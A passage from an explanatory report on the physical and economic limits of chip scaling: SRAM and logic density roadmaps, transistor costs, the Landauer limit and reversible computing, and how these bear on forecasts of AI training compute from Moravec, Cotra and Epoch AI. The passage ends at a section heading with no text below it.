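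TSMC could still advertise denser memory. Lammers reports 38.1 megabits per square millimetre for N2, compared with 32 for N5. The gain came from the circuits around the cells. In *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, LaPedus explains that N2's transistors have a better ratio of on-current to off-current, which lets twice as many cells share one column wire and its reading circuit. Cells of 0.021 square micrometres fill 67 percent of the area at 32 megabits per square millimetre and 80 percent at 38.1. Without smaller cells, density could rise by only another 25 percent, even if the surrounding circuits took up no space. Gordon Moore had seen the same limit in the CCD memory of 1975, which had almost no space left to remove between cells.

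The stall in SRAM scaling limits how much the whole chip can shrink. WikiChip Fuse considered a hypothetical processor with ten billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. On N16 it would cover 255 square millimetres, with SRAM taking up 18 percent of the area. On N5 it would cover 56 square millimetres, with 22 percent SRAM, and on a 3-nanometre process 44, with nearly 30 percent SRAM. Doubling the logic density once more would shrink the chip only to about 28 square millimetres, because the SRAM would stay the same size.

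### imec's plan to 2041

In May 2026 imec updated its logic roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists the dimensions below. The last column shows the cell area of N2 divided by that of each later generation.

| Generation | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Wire tracks | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 1 |
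| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 3.25 |

Cell area falls 3.25-fold in 12 years, so density would double every seven years, about the industry's pace since N5. A generation called A2 follows in 2041 and may use channels only a few atoms thick, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026).

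The 1.7 doublings can be split by source, much as Moore split the growth up to 1975. Wires run along each row of cells in parallel lanes called tracks, and the cell height is the number of tracks times the distance between wires. Halving the tracks from six to three gives one doubling, placing the wires closer together gives 0.4, and the smaller gate pitch gives 0.3. Nearly 60 percent of the planned gain therefore comes from what Moore called cleverness, meaning tighter layout without finer printing. This source will also run out, because a cell needs some tracks for its inputs and outputs. Without the reduction in tracks, density would double only about every 17 years.

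TSMC's plans match the first step closely in density but less well in timing. TSMC (2025) promised that A14 would have more than 20 percent higher logic density than N2, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* gives 23 percent, close to the 22 percent implied by imec's dimensions. TSMC began volume production of N2 in December 2025 and plans A14 for the second half of 2028. A gain of 23 percent in nearly three years amounts to one doubling every nine or ten years.

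imec's dates have moved before. An earlier version, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, had N2 in 2024 and A7 around 2030. Another imec roadmap, reported by Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034*, puts A3 in 2040, 15 years after N2. The doubling time would then be nearly nine years, and these dates mark the end of development, before production starts.

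The dimensions are targets for a typical process, and manufacturers don't have to follow them. TSMC reached a gate pitch of 45 nanometres at its 3-nanometre generation, two generations earlier than in imec's table, while Intel's 18A cells are 26 percent larger than imec's N2 cells.

The density of a complete chip will also grow less than that of its logic cells. TSMC's "chip density" figures assume a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. If logic became 3.25 times denser by 2038 and nothing else shrank, such a chip would be only 1.5 times denser. That is probably too pessimistic. TSMC expects A14 to raise the density of the mixed chip by about 20 percent, which would require the memory and analog circuits to become roughly 15 percent denser too.

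### What stops each dimension

Each gate pitch has to hold one gate, one metal contact and two spacers, the insulating walls that separate the gate from the contacts beside it. A pitch of 42 nanometres might consist of a 14-nanometre gate, a 16-nanometre contact and two 6-nanometre spacers. None of these parts can shrink much. A shorter gate leaks more, and below about 10 nanometres electrons start to tunnel from source to drain. A smaller contact has a higher resistance, which lowers the current. Thinner spacers increase the capacitance between gate and contact, so the circuit switches more slowly. imec therefore keeps the gate pitch at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5.

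Wires limit how far the height of the cell can shrink, because thinner wires have more resistance. Copper makes this worse, because it needs a lining to keep it from spreading into the insulation. If a wire is 11 nanometres wide and the lining takes up 2 nanometres on each side, only 7 nanometres are left for copper. From A10 onwards, imec plans to use ruthenium, which allows connections without a lining. Angstronomics points out that making transistors much smaller is useless if the wires that connect them can't shrink too.

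Printing also limits density. The finest line a machine can print is roughly 0.32 × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light (13.5 nanometres for extreme ultraviolet) and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect.

| Machine | NA | Finest line | Closest spacing of wires in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current machines | 0.33 | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 8 nm | 16 nm |
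| Hyper-NA (proposed) | 0.75 | about 6 nm | about 12 nm |

Always Be Curious gives a wire spacing of 22 nanometres for N2 and 12 to 16 nanometres for A3. Current machines can print the 22-nanometre spacing only by exposing a layer more than once, and the spacing for A3 is at or beyond the limit of High-NA machines. The larger aperture of High-NA machines also keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, a problem that worried Moore in 1995. imec expects manufacturers to adopt High-NA machines for A14. Intel plans to do so, but TSMC doesn't.

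Manufacturers increase density mainly by making cells shorter, which requires freeing up wiring tracks. They can do this by moving the power wires to the back of the wafer or by stacking the two types of transistor in a CFET.

### The disputed cost of a transistor

Moore based his 1965 forecast on cost, so a rise in density matters less if it no longer makes transistors cheaper. For decades, higher density did make them cheaper. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, the cost of a transistor used to fall by 20 to 30 percent a year.

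Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops stacked chips, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC put into mass production around 2012. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google also found, in 2023, that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next. Shah's agreement carries more weight because Google buys chips, while Or-Bach has a commercial interest in the end of ordinary shrinking.

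Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that the cost per transistor is now rising. In his consultancy's model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, the process TSMC will introduce after N2. He is more confident of the direction than of the amounts, which apply only to very large chips. Many of these chips are lost to defects, and they use less dense cells. An N5 wafer can hold close to 10 trillion transistors in the densest cells. If those also cost $5.40 per billion, the wafer would cost about $54,000, far above any reported price.

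Bajarin's own figures for factories suggest a smaller rise. Equipping a factory to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, 75 to 88 percent more. Logic density rose by a similar percentage from N5 to N2, so the capital cost per transistor hardly changed. The doubling in his model must come mostly from other costs, poorer yields, and circuits less dense than the best cells.

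Wafer prices are also in dispute. Press reports put the price of an N2 wafer at $30,000. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, estimated that 3-nanometre wafers sold in volume for thousands of dollars below $20,000. At $30,000, an N2 wafer would cost over 50 percent more for a 15 percent gain in density, so each transistor would cost at least 30 percent more. Jones doubted that customers would accept this and expected a lower price. But if a 3-nanometre wafer costs $18,000, an N2 wafer would have to cost less than $20,700 to make transistors cheaper.

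Manufacturers don't publish the cost of making a transistor, so every figure is an outsider's estimate. The estimates all show that this cost is no longer falling steadily, but they differ on whether it now stays the same or rises from one generation to the next.

Factory costs have risen more slowly than Rock's law implied. If costs had doubled every four years from the $3 billion of Moore's 1998 factory, a factory would cost nearly $400 billion in 2026. The actual cost is about $30 billion, which corresponds to one doubling about every eight years.

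### Is the law over?

In 2026 slides from Stanford, the computer scientist John Hennessy dates the end of Moore's law to about 2012, when the performance of general-purpose processors levelled off. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) compared the average number of transistors on the processors introduced in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. He concludes that the law is "definitely slowing". His data leave out graphics processors, which now have some of the highest transistor counts. He also used averages, whereas Moore's own graphs showed only the most complex chips.

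According to an article linked from Our World in Data's *Transistors per microprocessor*, Moore's law has predicted transistor counts accurately for 50 years. Intel (2023) presented stacked transistors as an advance that would extend the law. In *Is Moore’s law dead?*, imec describes the law as evolving and expects stacking to replace much of the shrinking, but concedes that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper.

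Those who say Moore's law continues can point to the number of transistors per package, because a package can hold several pieces of silicon, called chiplets. Nvidia's largest processors show how much this raises the count.

| Processor | Transistors | Main silicon (cm²) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi (2010) | 3 billion | 5.3 | 6 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 billion | 8.1 | 98 |
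| Blackwell (2024) | 208 billion | about 16 | about 130 |
| Rubin (2026) | 336 billion | about 16 | about 210 |

From 2022 to 2026, the number of transistors per package doubled every 1.9 years, slightly faster than Moore's revised rate, but density doubled only every 3.6 years. The rest of the growth came from using two large pieces of silicon per package instead of one. Both sides of the debate over whether Moore's law still holds can therefore cite these products as evidence.

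Whether today's chips meet the 1975 forecast depends on the starting point as well.

| Projection to 2026 | Components required |
|---|---|
| Intel's 4004 of 1971, doubling every two years | 440 billion |
| The CCD memory of 1975, doubling every two years | 1.6 trillion |
| Moore's published forecast, with annual doubling until 1980 | 8.8 trillion |

The first line starts from the 2,300 transistors that Danowitz and colleagues give for the 4004. Rubin has three quarters as many transistors as that line projects, or 38 percent if each of Rubin's two main pieces is counted as a separate chip. The other two lines start from a memory chip, whose regular cells pack more tightly than a processor's logic. Rubin has about a fifth as many transistors as the second line projects and a twenty-sixth as many as the third.

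The result changes again if the definition of a chip is loose enough to include Cerebras's processor, a single piece of silicon the size of a dinner plate. Its 4 trillion transistors put it above the second line, though its density is ordinary for the N5 generation.

Chiplets could keep the number of transistors growing for some time. 3D InCites' *Trillion Transistors at IEDM* (2024) describes an industry goal of reaching a trillion transistors by combining more chiplets and stacking transistors. TSMC's plans for 2027 include packages 9.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine exposes at once, and systems that fill a whole wafer.

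But if the transistor count doubles every two years until 2038, it will grow 64-fold, while logic density on imec's roadmap will grow 3.25-fold. Each package would then need about 20 times as much silicon. Starting from Rubin's 16 square centimetres, that is about 315 square centimetres, nearly half the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. Stacking the pieces would make the package smaller, but the factory would still have to process most of that silicon.

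Buyers would also have to pay for the additional transistors. If the cost per transistor stays flat, a package with 64 times as many costs about 64 times as much to make.

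## How far the energy cost of computing can still fall

A package with 64 times as many transistors would draw far more power unless each operation used less energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, one step in computing, and even the smallest circuits in today's chips use thousands of times more. Most of the difference comes from wires and supply voltage, which are hard to reduce much further.

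### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives addition as an example of such erasure. The sum 4 can come from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3, so a circuit that keeps only the sum loses information about its inputs.

A memory that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, leaving one possible state. Entropy equals k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2. Because total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. At room temperature this minimum, the Landauer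 limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Some physicists and philosophers doubted the argument, and nobody tested it directly for about fifty years because the heat was too small to measure. Experimenters then learned to calculate the heat from the path of a single particle and the forces on it. In the first test, in 2012, researchers in Lyon and their colleagues used a laser to hold a silica bead 2 micrometres wide, according to *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020). The bead could rest in either of two energy wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports that the average heat settled at the Landauer limit when they erased the bit slowly.

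The laser trap did not always erase the bit completely, so that test needed a correction. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem by steering a smaller bead with electric forces, which a computer updated every 10 milliseconds. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the bead, which erased nothing and took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work. Together, these results are strong evidence that the work goes into erasing the bit and not into moving the bead.

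Faster erasure took more energy. The formula that Jun and colleagues fitted to their data puts the energy for a 15-second erasure at about 2.1 kT, three times the Landauer limit.

Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a device that could serve as computer memory. They pushed a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconducting film, back and forth between two positions at 4.2 kelvin. The work per cycle was as low as four times the Landauer limit, though they only simulated erasing the bit.

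At 4.2 kelvin, the energy limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature. But *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (Kumar, 2015) shows that even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to bring the total back up to the room-temperature limit.

### What a reliable switch needs

Kumar calculates the chance of an error in a stored bit as e^(−E/kT), the same factor that governs leakage, where E is the height of the energy barrier. If the barrier were only the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, that chance would be one half and the bit would store no information. An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ requires a barrier of kT × ln(10²⁰), or about 46 kT. This is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 66 times the Landauer limit.

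Even an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ may be too high for a large processor. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, that rate gives about one error every seven seconds. Reducing this to one error a year takes about 61 kT, only a third more energy, because the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises.

Erasing a bit can produce little heat even when the energy barrier is high, if the barrier is changed slowly. Jun and colleagues did this with a barrier 13 kT high, and erasing took only about 0.7 kT. Conventional logic switches abruptly and turns all its switching energy into heat.

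### Where the rest of the energy goes

A small circuit with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads and a supply of 0.7 volts draws about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules (CV²) each time it charges. That is about 17,000 times the Landauer limit and 260 times the energy of a 46 kT switch. The table compares this energy with that of larger operations. Its last three rows use typical values collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

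| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switch with an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 66 |
| Charging 0.1 femtofarads to 0.7 volts | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 17,000 |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

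Wires account for much of the energy. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, so half a micrometre of wire has the 0.1 femtofarads in the example. Charging a one-millimetre wire takes 2,000 times as much energy. In the 1990s, the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* found that in future 0.1-micrometre technology, a wire that long would need about 1,200 times the switching energy of the smallest transistor. Smaller transistors do not solve this, because capacitance per micrometre hardly depends on a wire's size. Ho and colleagues found that industry roadmaps showed no reduction in it between 2007 and 2022.

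Voltage accounts for another large part. According to the National Academies, a CMOS logic gate can in principle still distinguish 0 from 1 at 50 to 100 millivolts. Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut switching energy 49-fold, but it would require a lower threshold voltage, and the added leakage would waste more energy than the change saved. Ho and colleagues cite simulations in which simple circuits used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, though they ran slowly at that voltage. They also cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. Lowering the voltage to that level would only halve today's switching energy.

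Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 × 10⁻¹² joules, over 500 times as much as one arithmetic operation on it. A chip can save most of this energy by using each number many times before fetching another, if the program allows it.

### An estimated ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a conventional chip could become, partly to find out whether energy costs would limit the training of AI systems. They counted operations on 4-bit numbers, about the lowest precision useful for neural networks, and added up two costs:

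energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy used by transistors, and the second is the energy used by wires. Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors switched, with one wire charged for each. The wires have an average length L and a capacitance c per unit of length, and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues gave a range for each quantity. The last column below shows the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

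| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules |
| Switches and wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (femtofarads per micrometre) | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

The lowest number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The highest number allows for control circuits and more frequent switching. The middle value for the energy per switch is about 42 kT, close to what a reliable switch needs.

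With every quantity at its middle value, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from each quantity's range many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way.

To compare this ceiling with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because the work of multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could still improve 207-fold, or between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold allowing for the typical error.

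The ranges reflect judgement, and some of the middle values are far from anything manufacturers plan. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the middle value, and they assume that future wires will shrink in proportion to the gate pitch. On imec's roadmap, the gate pitch shrinks by less than a fifth by 2038. With 190 nanometres of wire per transistor, today's capacitance, a supply of 0.5 volts and 300 switches per operation, the same formula gives only about a 15-fold improvement over the H100.

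Two omissions also make the ceiling optimistic. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because FinFETs leak very little. But at 0.1 volts, the bottom of their voltage range, a conventional transistor carries at most about 46 times as much current when on as when off, so it would leak heavily when off. They also counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. At the ceiling, a 16-bit operation would take about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, while fetching one number from DRAM today takes as much energy as 23,000 such operations.

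How much further energy efficiency can improve depends on how fast chips have progressed since the H100 of 2022. The energy efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would be 2.8 times as efficient by the end of 2026, leaving room for a further 74-fold improvement. Manufacturing alone seems to deliver slower gains. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's experimental sub-1-nanometre chip is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre chip of 2021. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every six and a half years and would have improved only 1.5-fold since 2022, leaving room for about a 135-fold improvement. Both estimates are extrapolated from trends rather than measured on current processors.

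### Why many stated limits proved loose

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) reviewed dozens of limits and found that few were close to what engineers faced. Limits based on one technology often failed, as did the predicted end dates for shrinking transistors. For example, manufacturers used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres down to the 14-nanometre generation, although the usual formula for the blurring of light puts the smallest feature they can print at about 69 nanometres. They did this partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right.

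Limits based on the constants of nature are harder to get around, but they are usually too far from current technology to matter. Markov cites two such calculations, in which Moore's law could continue for another 150 and 600 years. The Landauer limit is also far below the energy today's chips use. Ho and colleagues' ceiling is much closer, but it assumes conventional chips that separate memory from logic, send signals through ordinary wires and discard their switching energy.

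One limit that Markov considers reasonably tight comes from communication. Signals travel at a finite speed, so processors spread over a flat surface cannot all exchange results at once. A calculation that takes n steps on one processor takes at least about n^(1/3) steps on any number of processors in a plane, or n^(1/4) if they fill a volume. Ignoring constant factors, a million-step calculation would still take at least about 100 steps in a plane or 32 in a volume. Stacking chips therefore helps, but less than in proportion to the number of processors added.

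### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit does not apply to a computer that erases nothing. Landauer considered such a machine but thought its memory would fill up with records of old steps. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that such a computer could run a calculation forward, copy the answer and then run the calculation backward to return its working memory to the starting state. This takes about twice as long as running the calculation forward alone. Bennett later showed how to trade running time against memory.

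Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers its electric charge. In the method called adiabatic charging, the supply voltage rises gradually, so that the voltage across the transistor's resistance stays small. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the energy lost as

E = (RC / T) × CV²

where R is the resistance, C the capacitance and T the time the voltage takes to rise. For 0.1 femtofarads and 10,000 ohms, RC is one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). A rise lasting 100 picoseconds loses 1 percent of CV², and when the voltage falls again, most of the stored charge flows back to the supply.

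Thornton explains that the logic must be reversible too, because the circuit needs a path that matches the stored value to return the charge. Once it has erased the information that determines the path, it can only discharge abruptly. Erasing a bit then dissipates about CV², thousands of times more than kT ln 2. Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before chips get near the Landauer limit.

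Leakage limits how slowly the circuit can usefully run. If the circuit in the example leaks 10 nanoamperes at 0.7 volts, it loses the least energy when the voltage rises over about 84 picoseconds, and the loss is then about 2.4 percent of CV². A hundredfold reduction in leakage would lower the minimum loss only tenfold.

Adiabatic circuits are also larger and more complicated. Most designs carry each signal on two complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also need several supply voltages that rise and fall in sequence. Thornton notes that these circuits charge every node in every cycle, while ordinary logic uses switching energy only when a value changes. If a tenth of the nodes in an ordinary chip change in each cycle, an adiabatic version has to recover roughly 90 percent of its energy to match the ordinary chip's switching energy.

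Slower chips are then needed in greater numbers to do the same work. At half the speed, each operation loses half as much energy, so a chip uses a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of the original on half the power, as FirstPrinciples describes. Whether this saves money depends on the price of hardware. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a buyer would spend another $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500 in electricity. Adding chips makes more sense where power or cooling is scarce, or if chips sell for much closer to their production cost.

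### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

Research groups have built about a dozen adiabatic test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026). Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle was the inductor, the coil that stores the returned energy between cycles. Nearly all the energy circulating through the logic passes through this coil, so if the coil loses a tenth of its energy per cycle, the saving is limited to tenfold even if the logic loses no energy.

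The London company Vaire Computing has put this energy store on the same chip as the logic. In May, Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that its components could halve the electricity used in many computations. When Vaire tested its first complete chip, Ice River, in August 2025, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. TSMC advertises about the same saving for a single step, from its 3-nanometre to its 2-nanometre process. Vaire told eeNews Europe that Ice River contains only simple circuits, such as adders, because the engineers concentrated on the energy store. Ice River shows that energy recovery works on a chip, but not yet that it can compete in speed or cost.

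DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store more energy in a given area and lose very little. They need cooling, so he suggests using them first in the cold chips that control quantum computers. He estimates that one layer would be enough for an existing control chip that uses up to 165 milliwatts, but that a large AI accelerator would need hundreds.

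## What the limits mean for forecasts of AI computing power

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used the falling price of transistors to predict when intelligent machines will be built. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then extend the trend in computing prices until that much becomes affordable. Slower growth in transistor density should push these dates back, but density now accounts for only a small part of the growth in computing for AI, because companies have mostly bought more chips and run them for longer.

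### Moravec and the retina

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls estimating in 1974 that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second. He had charted a 100-fold fall in the cost of transistors per decade, and thought a million of Intel's new single-chip computers might together be enough.

Moravec's later estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain was 100 times higher than his earlier one. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which does work similar to that of robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching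 it takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction.

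AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, they would reach it in 2016. At 18 months per doubling, they would reach it in 2024, and at two years, in 2033. He predicted that home computers would have this much power before 2030, which allowed for some slowdown.

Moravec knew of the warnings that chips were near their limits and dismissed them. He wrote that engineers had given the same warnings in the mid-1970s and that the industry had solved the problems, partly by lowering voltages. He expected devices based on the interference of electron waves to replace ordinary transistors once those became too small. The voltage cuts ended within a decade, and factories still don't make processors from the devices he expected.

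Computing nevertheless became cheaper at roughly the rate Moravec's forecast required. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, cites data in which computing per dollar grew by 77 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, doubling about every 15 months. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts its 2025 price at $26,000. If each operation counts as one instruction, $1,000 bought about 38 million MIPS, over a third of Moravec's target. This comparison favours the H100, which reaches that speed only in the kind of arithmetic it was built for. Moravec meant general-purpose computers, which he thought might need ten or more times the resources of a specialised machine.

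Moravec's dates for machine intelligence changed more than his hardware trend did. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. The estimate of how much computation the brain does matters as much as the trend. Raising that estimate 100-fold, as Moravec did between 1974 and 1998, adds 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years at two years per doubling.

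### What Cotra assumed in 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published a much more detailed forecast based on "biological anchors". She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation required in several ways, most of them based on the brain, and compared it with

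affordable computation = operations per dollar × dollars spent

Better algorithms reduced the computing requirement each year. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that this improvement would level off by 2100, with computing about a million times cheaper.

Her assumption did not depend on transistors shrinking as before. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the sources she thought could together produce a 144-fold improvement in about 20 years. The last column gives each source's share of the total doublings.

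| Source | Factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 22% |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | 36% |
| Cheaper production and lower prices | 8 | 42% |
| All together | 144 | 100% |

A threefold gain from transistors in 20 years is modest, since logic density alone grows slightly more than that by 2038 on imec's roadmap. The largest factor rests on the argument that slower progress makes chips cheaper. If a design stays competitive for longer, its maker can spread the research costs over more copies, and factories have time to learn to produce it efficiently. Cotra considered the price forecast the least reliable part of her model.

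Other forecasters were more pessimistic about hardware. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the superforecasters' answers implied that the price of computing would halve only every 4.1 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years for Cotra. Putting their numbers into her model moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The difference in spending contributed most to the shift.

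The superforecasters considered retail prices, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts, so they answered somewhat different questions. Even so, according to Hadshar, computing was already cheaper in 2023 than the superforecasters had expected it to be in 2024 and than Cotra had expected it to be in 2025.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed they would become about 30 percent more efficient a year, and the actual improvement was about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already found many of the easy improvements, and then reduced the study's rate further.

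Together, computation and algorithms improved 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to an error of more than 200-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error came from algorithms, and the rest came from computation growing faster than expected.

Cotra's model depended on the price of computing continuing to fall, which it did even after growth in transistor density had slowed. One critic had described the model as little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, but it did not require the law to hold in the strict sense of transistor counts and density.

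### Why training computation grows fivefold a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent range is fourfold to sixfold a year.

Moore's revised rate, one doubling every two years, multiplies a quantity by √2, or 1.41, each year. Its share of fivefold growth is

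ln 1.41 / ln 5 = 0.35 / 1.61 = 22 percent

If transistor density doubled every two years, it would explain 25 percent of the growth in AI computing power at fourfold annual growth and 19 percent at sixfold, measured on a logarithmic scale. But density has doubled every six or seven years since TSMC's N5 process, and at that rate it would explain only about 7 percent.

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three factors, using the largest models of each period.

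| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Running time | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Performance per chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

These factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group of models, because Epoch AI does not have all three numbers for every model. The sample also starts earlier than the one used for the fivefold figure and covers more kinds of AI. The shares are therefore approximate, but they changed little when Epoch AI varied the number of models or the starting year.

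Growth in training computation can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in computation per dollar. Spending is not a fourth factor, because a developer who uses more chips for longer pays for more chip-hours. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for 78 percent of the fivefold annual growth in computation, and the other 22 percent comes from getting more computation per dollar. If computation per dollar had not improved, the same spending would still have increased training computation 3.5-fold a year, doubling it every 6.6 months instead of every 5.2.

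Running time will probably stop growing first. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a long run, so a developer who starts later can overtake it. If the computation available to a developer, counting better algorithms, grows in proportion to e^(gt), and each run uses only what was available when it started, then a run from time s to a deadline T achieves a total proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s). This total is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. With computation per dollar growing by 49 percent a year and algorithms improving threefold a year, g is 1.5 and the best length is eight months, or less if budgets are also growing.

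Epoch AI used a similar model and concluded that the growth of training computation could slow after 2027 when training runs stop getting longer. With the other factors unchanged, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.3-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

### Why AI chips improved faster than density

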